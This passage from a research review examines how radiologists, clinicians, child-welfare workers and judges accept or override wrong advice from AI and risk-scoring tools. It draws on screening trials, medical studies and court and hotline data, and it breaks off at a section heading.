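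These tests measured skill without AI. No study appears to have compared how often individual radiologists accept an AI's errors in a test with how often they do so in the clinic. That comparison would probably be even harder, because each radiologist would see only a few cancers that the AI missed.

### The earlier failure of computer-aided detection

An earlier computer system for mammography, computer-aided detection (CAD), showed promise in reader studies that did not hold in practice. It marked suspicious areas on scans for radiologists to check. Pesapane recounts in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* (2026) that American clinics adopted CAD widely and insurers paid for it. Years later, studies of hundreds of thousands of women did not find the expected benefit.

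Pesapane blames both the technology and the way doctors evaluated and used CAD. In reporting their Milan experiment, he and his colleagues argue that over-reliance on CAD's marks may have contributed to its failure. That is plausible, but CAD also had technical weaknesses, and the overall results don't show how much each contributed. Reader studies made CAD look better than it proved to be, which shows that laboratory results can be wrong about whether a system helps. It would therefore be unwise to assume that reader studies always exaggerate the harm of AI.

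### AI in German screening

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports the PRAIM study, which followed 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites from 2021 to 2023. Two radiologists read each scan, and if either found it suspicious, a conference of radiologists discussed it. For each scan, each radiologist could choose whether to use a viewer with AI made by the company Vara. Some of Vara's staff took part in the study.

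The AI tagged the least suspicious scans, more than half of the total, as "normal" in the radiologist's list. If a radiologist judged a scan unsuspicious but the AI rated it highly suspicious, the AI showed a warning and asked the radiologist to reconsider, a feature the researchers call a safety net. The AI group consisted of women for whom at least one of the two radiologists had used this viewer.

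After adjustment for differences between the groups, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without. They recalled about the same number of women, 37.4 per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without. More than half of the additional cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that might never have caused harm, so patients may benefit less than the rise in detection suggests.

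Radiologists spent less time on scans that the AI tagged as normal. The median was 16 seconds, compared with 30 seconds for scans with no tag or warning and 99 seconds for those that set off the safety net. This could be a sign of over-reliance, but scans tagged normal should also be easier to read. The study could not record reading times without AI, which would have helped to separate the two explanations.

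The safety net warns radiologists after they have made their own decision, as in the last part of a two-step experiment. The AI showed 2,233 warnings. Radiologists accepted 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses, and rejected 1,156 (52%). Eisemann and colleagues do not yet know how many of the rejected warnings concerned real cancers.

If none did, 2,029 of the warnings were false alarms, and radiologists accepted 873 of them, or 43%. That is a little above the 34% in Milan for wrong advice that came after the radiologist's decision, but the two tasks are too different for the similarity to mean much. Most of the 873 acceptances did little harm, because colleagues dismissed 536 of these cases without recalling the woman. Accepting a doubtful warning was also sensible, since about one in 11 of the warnings shown led to a cancer diagnosis.

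### Cancers on scans tagged normal

The "normal" tags allow a closer comparison with the study by Taib and colleagues. The AI assessed every scan in PRAIM, including those radiologists read without it, so the published counts show how many of the AI's misses radiologists caught in each group.

| Scans that the AI rated normal | Read with AI | Read without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Number of scans | 154,891 | 107,164 |
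| Sent to a conference | 5.2% | 5.1% |
| Cancers found | 20 | 25 |
| Cancers found per 100,000 scans | 13 | 23 |

In PRAIM, radiologists who used AI found these cancers at a 45% lower rate than those who did not. The fall from 71% to 39% in the reader study is also 45% in relative terms. This match is not confirmation, because the PRAIM figure is based on only 45 cancers and the true difference could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 70%.

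The groups also differed in ways that these raw counts do not adjust for. Radiologists chose when to use the AI viewer, and some switched to other software for scans that needed discussion. If a radiologist noticed something on a scan tagged normal and switched before reporting it, the cancer could have counted as detected without AI.

The conference figures are evidence against careless reading. If radiologists had stopped examining scans tagged normal, they should have sent fewer of those scans for discussion, but the two groups sent about the same share. The radiologists could still have overlooked the scans that showed cancer, so PRAIM does not rule out that the laboratory result also holds in real screening.

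Even if over-reliance caused the whole difference, the harm would have been small compared with the gains. At the detection rate without AI, radiologists in the AI group would have found 36 cancers instead of 20 on the scans tagged normal. The safety net led to 204 diagnoses, although the other radiologist might have caught some of those cancers anyway.

### AI in Swedish screening

The Swedish MASAI trial assigned women at random to screening with or without AI, so radiologists' choices could not distort the comparison. The AI gave each scan a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists read it. The group without AI had two readers for every scan. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, brings together the results for about 106,000 women:

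| Result | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists' reading workload also fell by 44%. Interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds, matter here because they can include cancers that both the AI and the radiologist missed. A large rise in over-reliance with no offsetting benefit would have increased interval cancers, but they fell slightly. That fall could be due to chance, and the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer.

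### Why better screening does not rule out over-reliance

MASAI shows that screening with AI found more cancers overall. It does not show whether radiologists became worse at finding the ones that the AI missed, because gains on other cancers could hide that loss. The formula for spoiled decisions can be adapted to estimate its size:

*loss in overall sensitivity = share of cancers the AI misses × fall in radiologists' sensitivity on those cancers*

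In the set used by Taib and colleagues, the AI missed 14 of 40 cancers (35%), and radiologists' sensitivity on those 14 fell by 32 percentage points. A better system might miss 10% of cancers.

| Share of cancers the AI misses | Fall in sensitivity on those cancers | Loss in overall sensitivity | Gain on the other cancers needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35%, as in the reader study | 32 points | 11.2 points | 17.2 points |
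| 10%, assumed | 32 points | 3.2 points | 3.6 points |
| 10%, and radiologists find none of them | 71 points | 7.1 points | 7.9 points |

If the AI misses 10% of cancers, a fairly small improvement on the cancers it finds would outweigh the loss on those it misses. MASAI's gain of 6.7 points in sensitivity would be compatible with a fall on the missed cancers as large as in the reader study. Radiologists would need to have gained 11 points on the 90% of cancers that the AI finds, which would add 9.9 points to overall sensitivity, while the fall on the other 10% subtracted 3.2. A programme can therefore find more cancers in total while becoming worse at finding those that the AI misses.

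The 10% is only an illustration. The AI in the Swedish reader study missed 31% of the cancers, though these included some that doctors diagnosed up to two years after the scan and that may not have been visible at the time.

The calculation also assumes that acceptance given error stays the same when errors are rare, which may not be true. In the reader study by Taib and colleagues, 14 of the AI's 20 negative results were wrong, so an attentive reader could have learned not to rely on them. In PRAIM, radiologists found cancer on only about one in 5,800 of the scans tagged normal. People who see an AI succeed that consistently may stop looking for its mistakes, as the chatbot experiment by Jones and colleagues suggests.

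In an editorial quoted by Hall (2026) in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, Paola Clauser warns that even experienced radiologists who are used to an AI performing well might not notice if it gets worse after a software update. She recommends regular local checks. The ten NHS readers had little experience with AI, so we can't tell from their results what happens after years of use. If radiologists came to miss every cancer that the AI missed, the loss at a 10% miss rate would more than double (last row of the table).

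Having two radiologists read each scan might limit the harm, since one can catch an error the other misses. But if both see the same AI result, they may make the same mistake. In the Swedish reader study, radiologists detected fewer cancers overall with AI than without it, despite double reading and a discussion of flagged scans.

### What PRAIM and MASAI would need to report

To test the assumption, both studies would need to report how often radiologists found the cancers that the AI had missed, with and without its advice. They would have to count cancers that appeared later as well as those found at screening, because the screening count omits cancers that everybody missed. They would also need the AI's original result for every scan and each radiologist's decision before the discussion.

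The PRAIM study already has the AI's results for both groups. Eisemann and colleagues plan a follow-up after two to three years, which could add data on interval cancers and show how many of the 1,156 rejected warnings were correct. They would still have to adjust for radiologists' choices about when to use the AI viewer.

MASAI could provide stronger evidence because it assigned women at random. Researchers would need AI scores for the scans in the group without AI, which they could get by running the same version of the AI on the stored images. However, low-scoring scans in the AI group had only one reader, so a missed cancer might result from the loss of the second reader rather than from over-reliance. A future trial could separate these effects by hiding the score from radiologists on a random sample of low-scoring scans and comparing their decisions with those on low-scoring scans where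 they could see it.

MASAI recorded roughly 360 to 420 cancers in each group, including interval cancers. If the AI missed 10% of them, the comparison would include about 40 cancers per group and have a margin of error of about 21 percentage points. It could detect a fall as large as the one Taib and colleagues found, but not a fall half as large.

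## Doctors using language models: written cases, simulated consultations and clinics

Biopsies and later scans show which screening decisions were right, but most visits to a general doctor have no such check. A patient may recover despite taking the wrong drug, or get worse and go to another clinic. To study what doctors do with a language model's wrong advice, researchers have used written cases and simulated patients, for which they know the diagnosis in advance. They have also run studies in real clinics, where other doctors have to judge the advice from the notes.

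### Written cases

Experiments of this kind began before language models were common in medicine. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) cites a 2023 study of 457 clinicians by Jabbour and colleagues. Advice from a systematically biased AI lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and image-based explanations did not significantly reduce that loss.

Early trials of language models mostly tested whether access to one helped doctors. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, found that doctors with GPT-4 did not reason significantly better about written cases than doctors with conventional resources. The researchers did not plant errors in GPT-4's advice, so the trial could not measure how many of them a doctor would accept.

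*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial of how errors in AI advice affect doctors' diagnostic reasoning. In the summer of 2025, 44 doctors in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which covered how to evaluate its output critically. They were free to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half of the doctors had error-free recommendations, while the other half had recommendations into which the researchers had inserted errors for three of the six cases. Three doctors scored the reasoning without knowing which group each answer came from.

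| Measure | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

These averages include the three cases on which both groups had good advice. If the groups did equally well on those, doctors in the second group chose a wrong diagnosis in about 38% of the cases with planted errors. Acceptance given error would be at most about 38%, because the doctors may have made some of the wrong diagnoses without being influenced by the advice. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the rate among doctors who read the flawed advice could be higher.

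Both groups worked with AI, so the fall combines the harm from wrong advice with the loss of any help that correct advice would have given. Because every participant had taken the course, the trial can't show whether the training made them more careful.

A follow-up trial by Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a remedy on 72 doctors trained in using AI. The advice came from a newer model, ChatGPT-5.1, and again contained errors in three of six cases. Half of the doctors saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a benchmark, along with an accuracy rating and a traffic-light colour for each case. The ratings were averages from three language models of different families. Doctors who saw this information scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). A single score for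 all six cases does not show whether they got better at spotting errors or just checked everything more. The remedy also depends on the three rating models not making the same mistakes as ChatGPT.

Showing doctors the model's reasoning may help less. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, doctors answered once on their own, again after seeing a model's output, and a third time after seeing its full reasoning. After a biased output, their second answers often stayed the same or got worse, and seeing the reasoning did not reduce this effect. However, the estimates are extremely imprecise, and some of the unchanged answers may have been right.

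Wrong AI estimates affected junior radiology residents far more than senior ones in a study by Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*. Ten junior and ten senior residents read written reports of invented breast cases, each with an AI estimate of the cancer risk. When the estimate was wrong instead of right, the share of correct management decisions fell from 77% to 45% among the junior residents, but only from 91% to 89% among the senior ones. In the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, however, even the most experienced radiologists were much less accurate when the AI's suggestion was wrong. The written format may explain the difference, because the reports already described the findings in words and a trained reader could see that an estimate did not fit them, whereas a mammogram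 leaves more room for doubt.

### Simulated consultations

In a written case someone has already picked out the relevant facts, whereas in a consultation the doctor has to ask for them. An AI's suggestions may change what the doctor asks next.

In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) had 13 Spanish family doctors each hold 20 spoken consultations with patients simulated by a language model. The researchers deliberately chose difficult cases. An assistant made by Medsys AI, a company listed among the researchers' affiliations, transcribed each conversation and suggested possible diagnoses during it. The researchers randomised whether the doctor saw these suggestions. Doctors then submitted up to three diagnoses, which included the right one in 75% of consultations where they saw the suggestions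 and 65% where they did not.

The researchers could not use a two-step design because the suggestions kept changing during the conversation. Instead, they looked at consultations in which the assistant's high-likelihood suggestion was wrong and counted how often the doctor's first-listed diagnosis matched it. They made the same count for consultations in which the assistant had run in the background, unseen by the doctor, so any match had to be a coincidence. The published totals allow a similar count for correct suggestions.

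| Assistant's suggestion | Doctor's diagnosis matched it when shown | Doctor's diagnosis matched it when hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 29 of 51 (57%) | 19 of 47 (40%) |
| Right | 73 of 89 (82%) | 47 of 73 (64%) |

After adjustment, doctors matched a wrong suggestion 17 percentage points more often when they were shown it, but the difference could be due to chance (confidence interval −3 to 37). Doctors would probably have made most of these mistakes without the assistant. The assistant worked from the same conversation as the doctor, so if the doctor never asked the question that would have revealed the illness, neither had that information.

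Matches with correct suggestions rose by about 18 points, almost the same amount. Doctors therefore seem to have moved towards whatever the assistant suggested, with little sign that they could tell good suggestions from bad.

The totals also allow a rough estimate of how many correct diagnoses the wrong suggestions displaced. Without the assistant, doctors listed the right diagnosis first in 61 consultations, and 47 of those matched a right hidden suggestion. The other 14 were among the 47 consultations in which the hidden suggestion was wrong. By the same subtraction, doctors who saw the suggestions were right in 6 of the 51 consultations in which the suggestion was wrong. These numbers are small, and the calculation ignores differences between doctors and cases, but they suggest that the assistant made doctors less accurate when it was wrong, even though it helped overall.

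Cusacovich and colleagues also report that the assistant raised accuracy by 44 points on the hardest quarter of cases and lowered it by 8 points on the easiest. They rightly treat this as exploratory. They measured difficulty by how unassisted doctors had done in the same experiment, with about three consultations per case. If those doctors happened to do badly on a case, it would count as hard, and the assistant would appear to help on it even if it had no effect.

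### Harmful advice in Nairobi's clinics

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its clinicians are clinical officers, who diagnose and prescribe independently after three years of training and a one-year internship. In February 2024, Penda added a tool called AI Consult to its electronic records. In the first version, a clinician pressed a button to send the notes to GPT-4o and received written feedback.

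The records held the notes from before and after the feedback, so they resemble a two-step experiment with real patients. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), trained Kenyan physicians reviewed 1,469 of these consultations from July to September 2024. They found harmful recommendations in 115 (7.8%). Clinicians appeared to adopt the harmful advice fully in 25 of these cases, partly in 42 and not at all in 48. Acceptance given error was therefore 58%, or 22% if only full adoption counts. Harmful advice reached the final notes in 4.6% of the reviewed consultations. Follow-up reviews found no patients harmed by it.

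By the researchers' count, clinicians acted on 22% of helpful recommendations, so they seemed more than twice as likely to follow harmful advice as helpful advice.

Reluctance to edit notes could explain much of this gap. A later audit of the 37 most serious cases found that many were matters of judgment, and that in most the tool had failed to object to something, such as a wrong treatment already in the clinician's notes. A clinician who then changed nothing could be counted as following harmful advice, whereas following a helpful correction meant rewriting the plan. Clinicians made no changes in response to the tool in 62% of all consultations. Errors already in the notes would not count under the appropriateness view, so the 58% probably overstates how often the tool misled clinicians.

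Clinicians also had reason to doubt the tool, as some of its advice involved tests or drugs that the clinics did not have. In *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues (2026) studied the tool's use and the views of 42 staff. Agweyu and colleagues cite an earlier version of that work as evidence that clinicians lost confidence when the tool's advice did not fit local practice.

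### Alerts that appear without a request

Penda replaced the button in January 2025 with a version that checked every visit. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe how it works. When a clinician finishes a part of the record, such as the diagnosis or the medicines, and moves on, the software sends the notes so far to GPT-4o. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action:

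- Green means no concerns and appears as a tick.
- Yellow means moderate concerns and appears as a bell, which the clinician may open or ignore.
- Red means a safety-critical concern and appears as a pop-up. The clinician has to acknowledge it before continuing but need not follow it.

The colours rate the clinician's notes, unlike the traffic light in the Pakistani follow-up trial, which rated the AI's advice.

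Penda first considered running the check when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory. But by then the clinician had often explained the plan and was uncomfortable taking it back. Early versions also raised so many red alerts about missing details in patients' histories that Penda relaxed the threshold, because clinicians start to ignore alerts when they see too many. Written cases involve neither problem, so they could overstate how readily clinicians act on good advice.

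The software rechecks the notes during the visit, so its logs record whether a red alert cleared after an edit, though not whether the alert was correct. Over the study, the share of visits with an initial red alert fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who had the tool. Korom and colleagues interpret this as clinicians learning to avoid mistakes. Clinicians may also have learned to write their notes in a way that avoided red alerts.

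The study covered 39,849 visits, and about half of the clinicians had the tool. To count mistakes independently of the alerts, the researchers, mainly from Penda and OpenAI, had outside physicians rate anonymized patient notes.

| Type of error | Relative reduction with AI Consult | Visits needed to avoid one error |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 32% | 11 |
| Tests | 10% | 28 |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 18 |
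| Treatment | 13% | 14 |

These figures imply that, without the tool, raters found a diagnostic error in about a third of visits and a treatment error in more than half, so they must have counted many minor faults. The reduction in treatment errors was 13% when humans did the rating and 22% when GPT-4.1 did. A language model may rate notes more highly if another model from the same company helped shape them, which is a reason to keep human raters in studies like this.

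After an initial period, Penda began actively encouraging clinicians to use the tool, and the difference in errors between the two groups of clinicians grew. Encouragement may not fully explain the increase, because Penda had also been changing the tool during that first period and clinicians were gaining practice with it. But clinicians had disregarded much of the first version's correct advice, and they plausibly benefited from being persuaded to take more of it.

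### The randomised trial

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, then randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the automatic version. They enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. Failure included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care and having a missed diagnosis. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but this could be due to chance. The trial was large enough to detect a halving of failures but not a modest improvement. Reviewers again rated the diagnoses and treatment plans in the AI group's notes more highly.

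Six family physicians also examined 1,000 of the tool's outputs that carried red alerts. They judged 918 safe and appropriate, 40 neutral and 42 unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The six physicians considered only 284 of the clinicians' 1,000 responses to the advice justified.

That last figure suggests widespread under-reliance. Even if every refusal and every response to neutral or unsafe advice was unjustified, more than 400 other unjustified responses must have come from clinicians who at least partly followed safe advice. Presumably they left out an important part of it.

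The overall adherence rate of 77% is a poor measure of over-reliance, because nearly all the advice was good. A diagram in the paper groups the alerts by the quality of the advice and the clinician's response, which is the breakdown needed to calculate acceptance given error. But with only 42 unsafe outputs, any such rate would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. A review of red alerts also misses cases in which the tool showed a green tick beside a wrong plan, which could discourage a second look in the same way as a "normal" tag on a scan that shows cancer.

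### Comparing the three settings

| Setting | How researchers know the advice was wrong | Clinicians who ended up with the wrong advice | How many would have done so anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written cases, Pakistan | They planted the errors | Up to about 38% of flawed cases | Unknown, since nobody worked without AI |
| Simulated consultations, Spain | They knew the diagnosis | 57% | About 40% |
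| Clinics, first version of AI Consult | Physicians reviewed the notes | 58%, including partial adoption | Unknown, but probably many |
| Clinics, alert logs alone | They do not know | Not measurable | Not measurable |

In all three settings, clinicians were free to reject wrong advice, but it often ended up in their answers or notes. The 57% and 58% figures are similar only by coincidence. The first counts matching diagnoses in a setting where the assistant was wrong in more than a third of consultations, while the second counts any trace of a harmful recommendation in a setting where such advice was much rarer. Judging by the Spanish figures, both would probably be much lower if researchers could exclude the mistakes clinicians would have made alone.

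The settings differ more on under-reliance. Doctors in the simulation eventually agreed with 82% of correct suggestions, while clinicians at Penda acted on about a fifth of the beneficial advice from the first version of the tool. Penda's larger problem was that clinicians ignored good advice, but an employer who had seen only the simulation might have concentrated on making staff more sceptical.

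None of these studies tested the same doctors in two settings, so they don't show whether doctors who accept planted errors in written cases also accept more wrong advice with real patients. Penda could test this by giving its clinical officers a set of written cases and reviewing their real consultations, though the review would take a lot of work. At the first version's rate of harmful advice, finding 20 examples for each clinician would mean reading about 250 consultations per clinician, or more than 25,000 for 100 clinicians. With a more accurate model, harmful advice would be rarer and reviewers would have to read even more.

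Comparing designs would take less work than scoring individual clinicians. In a random half of visits, AI Consult could display its advice with the accuracy ratings that helped doctors in the Pakistani follow-up trial. Reviewers could then check whether clinicians who saw the ratings adopted less of the harmful advice without also ignoring more of the good advice.

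## Child protection and bail: officials with risk scores

At Penda, reviewers had to judge from the notes which advice was wrong. At a child-abuse hotline in Pennsylvania, a software fault caused staff to see some wrong risk scores, and researchers could later work out the correct ones.

### A fault on a child-abuse hotline

In Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, workers at the child abuse and neglect hotline decide which reports the county should investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which scores each report from 1 to 20. For every child in the report, one statistical model estimates the risk that the authorities will remove the child from home, and another estimates the risk that someone will report the child again. The worker sees the highest of these scores. If any child's removal score is 18 or more, the tool also shows a "mandatory"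 flag, and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to turn the report down.

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied the first 17 months, when the tool's database queries sometimes wrongly returned zero for facts about a family, including its history with the child welfare system. The researchers recalculated the scores from the corrected data and compared them with the scores shown to workers.

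This comparison is a rare direct measure of acceptance given error at work. The staff were making real decisions, and the county discovered the fault only later. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that deliberately running a trial of this kind would be unethical.

| What the worker saw | Reports investigated |
|---|---|
| "Mandatory" flag, all cases | 66% |
| "Mandatory" flag, shown by mistake | 57% |
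| Score of 11–15, correct or too high | About 30% |
| Score of 11–15, too low | Almost 60% |

Workers followed 57% of the mistaken flags, a lower rate than for flags in general. De-Arteaga and colleagues take this difference as a sign that workers could recognise some of the mistakes. The evidence is stronger for reports whose displayed scores were too low. Workers investigated these about twice as often as other reports with the same displayed score. More than half of these investigations led the county to open a case for the family, compared with 15% for the other reports in that range.

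Workers could notice the fault's effects because they had the caller's account and could look up the family's records themselves. Many had also learned the job before the tool existed. A correctly calculated score can also be wrong about a child, and that kind of error may not show in the records, so the 57% is a poor guide to how often workers accept such errors. The recalculated scores also partly reflect information from after the call, because a person's role in a case, such as suspected perpetrator, could change later.

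### Did the mistaken flags influence workers?

The comparison between 57% and 66% doesn't show whether a mistaken flag changed anyone's decision. Most flagged reports did have high scores, so workers would have investigated more of them anyway. Workers also investigated about 45% of all reports, so they would probably have looked into many of the wrongly flagged ones without a flag. To measure the flag's influence, researchers need to compare wrongly flagged reports with similar reports that had no flag.

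The same researchers, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022), did this in a later paper with nearly the same title, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*. They estimated that a mistaken flag raised the odds of an investigation about 2.4 times, though the result missed their strict threshold for significance. When workers did investigate these reports, the county was less likely to open or reopen a case. Both findings suggest some over-reliance on the flag. However, the data included only 41 wrongly flagged reports, so a rate of 57% has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points, and even its difference from 66% could be due to chance.

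The flag was missing by mistake from many more reports. Workers investigated these about as often as reports that correctly showed a flag. A missing flag could have led them to overlook a serious case, the error of omission that worried early automation researchers, but Fogliato and colleagues found good evidence that workers avoided this error.

The fault did not affect families at random, which makes both results harder to interpret. Fogliato and colleagues could partly predict the size of the error in a family's score from its records, and neither they nor the county could reproduce the fault. Families whose scores were too low may have differed from other families in ways that call workers noticed but the model did not capture.

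### Later studies of the same agency

Several researchers have since asked whether the county would do better to follow the tool more closely. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, compared workers' decisions with those the tool would have made alone. The tool would have sent investigators to 68% of Black children and 50% of white children, a gap of 18 percentage points. When workers made the decisions using the tool, the rates were 50% and 43%, a gap of 7 points.

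Their comparison of accuracy was less stable. In the original analysis, the tool alone was correct for 51.0% of children and workers using the tool for 46.5%. The county then supplied corrected data and advised the researchers to exclude different cases. In the new analysis, the tool was correct for 48.4% and the workers for 50.4%. Stapleton and colleagues no longer think their data can show which is more accurate. A researcher scoring overrides with the first dataset would have concluded that workers relied on the tool too little, but might have concluded the opposite with the second.

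Two studies also compared workers' decisions before and after they had the tool. Fogliato and colleagues found that the racial gap in investigations was 9 percentage points in both periods. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, used data from 2010 to 2019 and found that the gap, initially 11 points, narrowed by about 3. It narrowed most among the reports with the highest scores, where the flag usually made investigation the default.

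They also found fewer mistakes of both kinds. The share of reports that workers turned down but that were followed within six months by a child's removal fell by 22% for white children and 11% for Black children. The share that led to an investigation in which no allegation was confirmed fell by 18% for both groups. Two of the three authors helped to develop the tool, and a comparison over time can't rule out every other change at the agency as a cause. But similar errors did not fall among the more serious reports that the county must always investigate, so a general improvement in the agency's work is unlikely to explain the results. If the tool was responsible, workers gained from relying on it somewhat more than on their own judgment, while still overriding many of its flags.

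### Changed minds and matching decisions in bail cases

In American courts, a judge decides whether a defendant may go home to await trial and on what conditions, such as a cash payment. Some courts give the judge a risk score. A common one, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), uses nine facts about the defendant to estimate risks such as a missed court date or a new arrest.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, review the research on how people use risk scores. In a 2019 laboratory study by Nina Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, participants changed their prediction about a defendant in 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. In a randomised trial in a court, by Kosuke Imai, Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues, decisions followed the recommendation of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) 70% of the time. The 70% measures agreement with the advice, which can include decisions the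 judge would have made without it, so comparing it with the 7% doesn't show that judges rely on algorithms ten times as much as laboratory participants do.

But the 7% is how often participants changed their minds, while the 70% is an agreement rate, which includes decisions the judge would have made anyway. Suppose a participant makes 100 two-option predictions. Their first answer matches the algorithm's in 66 cases, and they switch to its answer in seven of the other 34.

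| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cases in which the person changed their prediction | 7 ÷ 100 | 7% |
| Advice-taking rate | 7 ÷ 34 | 21% |
| Final agreement with the algorithm | (66 + 7) ÷ 100 | 73% |

The same behaviour measures 7% by the laboratory's method and 73% by the court's. Agreement can be high even when advice has no influence. If a judge and an algorithm each independently choose the lenient option in 80% of cases, they will agree in 68% of cases.

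An experiment in court can correct for this as the Spanish consultation study did, by producing a recommendation for every defendant but showing it to the judge in only half of the cases. Any rise in agreement when the judge sees the recommendation measures its influence. That rise would be comparable with the change in agreement in a laboratory, but with the 7% only if every change of mind in the laboratory was towards the advice.

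### Judges who override the algorithm

Most of the evidence from courts points to under-reliance. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (Almog, 2025) cites a study by Victoria Angelova and colleagues in which 90% of judges did worse than an algorithm when they overrode its recommendations. On that evidence, those judges could have made better decisions by always following the algorithm.

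To find out why a few judges did better than the algorithm, Angelova and colleagues examined additional details from the case reports. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, these details helped to predict the decisions of the better judges but not those of the worse ones. The better judges were less likely to release defendants when there were aggravating circumstances or a charge of violence against an adult. The worse ones were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which does little to predict whether a defendant will cause trouble before trial. The sample had only 62 judges, so there were few successful overriders to study.

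Judges can also go wrong by giving too much weight to the current charge. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues compared judges' bail decisions with a machine-learning model and found that judges often treated high-risk defendants as low-risk when the charge was minor, and did the reverse when it was serious. In their simulations, which no court tested, following the model could have cut crime by up to 25% with no change in the number of people in jail, or the number in jail by up to 42% with no increase in crime.

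The randomised trial found less evidence that a score helps. Giving the judge the PSA made no significant difference to how often the court released people who went on to offend, or imposed harsher conditions on people who would not have offended. The trial covered 1,891 cases, and the main outcomes occurred in roughly 30% of them, so it could easily have missed a change of three or four percentage points. It also evaluated only one judge, as Grimon and Mills (2025) point out in *Better Together?*, so we can't conclude much from it about judges in general.

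A low rate of agreement with a score counts as under-reliance only if the score's advice was better than the decisions judges made instead. Using data from the same trial, Ben-Michael and colleagues estimated that following the PSA alone would have led to unnecessary cash bail more often than the judge's decisions did, so the judge may have been right to override it. Most of the judges studied by Angelova and colleagues, by contrast, did worse by overriding the advice.

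Judges may defer heavily to some advisers. In a 1975 study cited by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, judges said they considered many factors when setting bail but appeared to follow the prosecutor's recommendation almost exclusively. A court that worried only about deference to machines could overlook greater deference to people. People may also rely less on an algorithm if they worry about how that looks to others, as Almog found in an online experiment.

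### The missing outcomes

A laboratory researcher knows the right answer to every question, but nobody in a bail court learns whether a jailed defendant would have offended or missed a court date if released. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the outcomes used to label decisions right or wrong exist for only some cases.

Suppose an algorithm recommends jail for 100 defendants. The judge releases 60 of them, and 42 of these stay out of trouble, so the algorithm was wrong about at least 42. The judge jails the other 40, and no record can show how many of those recommendations were wrong. Acceptance given error therefore depends on how those 40 would have behaved:

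| Assumption about the 40 jailed defendants | Wrong recommendations accepted | All wrong recommendations | Acceptance given error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All would have caused trouble | 0 | 42 | 0% |
| 60% would have | 16 | 58 | 28% |
| 30% would have, the same rate as those released | 28 | 70 | 40% |
| None would have | 40 | 82 | 49% |

The same court records could therefore come from a careful judge or from one who accepts about half of the algorithm's mistakes. If the judge jailed people because of warning signs that the algorithm could not detect, the jailed defendants would be more dangerous than released defendants with the same score. Assuming that the two groups pose the same risk would then exaggerate the judge's over-reliance.

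Kleinberg and colleagues could reduce the problem because their court assigned cases to judges at random. Strict and lenient judges therefore saw similar defendants, and the people lenient judges released showed what might have happened if strict judges had released some of those they jailed. For defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed, the researchers had to try different assumptions.

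Even the recorded outcomes are imperfect. Arrests depend on where the police patrol as well as on who commits crimes. The county's hotline model predicts removal from home, which is a proxy for serious harm and depends partly on the county's own decisions. If an investigator arranges help for a struggling family and the child stays safely at home, the investigation can look unnecessary in the record. Rittenhouse and colleagues acknowledge this problem with one of their measures of false alarms.

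Risk scores also differ from diagnoses because they estimate the chance of a future event. If a defendant's risk is correctly estimated at 30%, the event usually won't happen, and this doesn't make the estimate wrong. The hypothetical example simplifies this by counting each recommendation as right or wrong according to what happened afterwards.

### When a laboratory task resembles the real one

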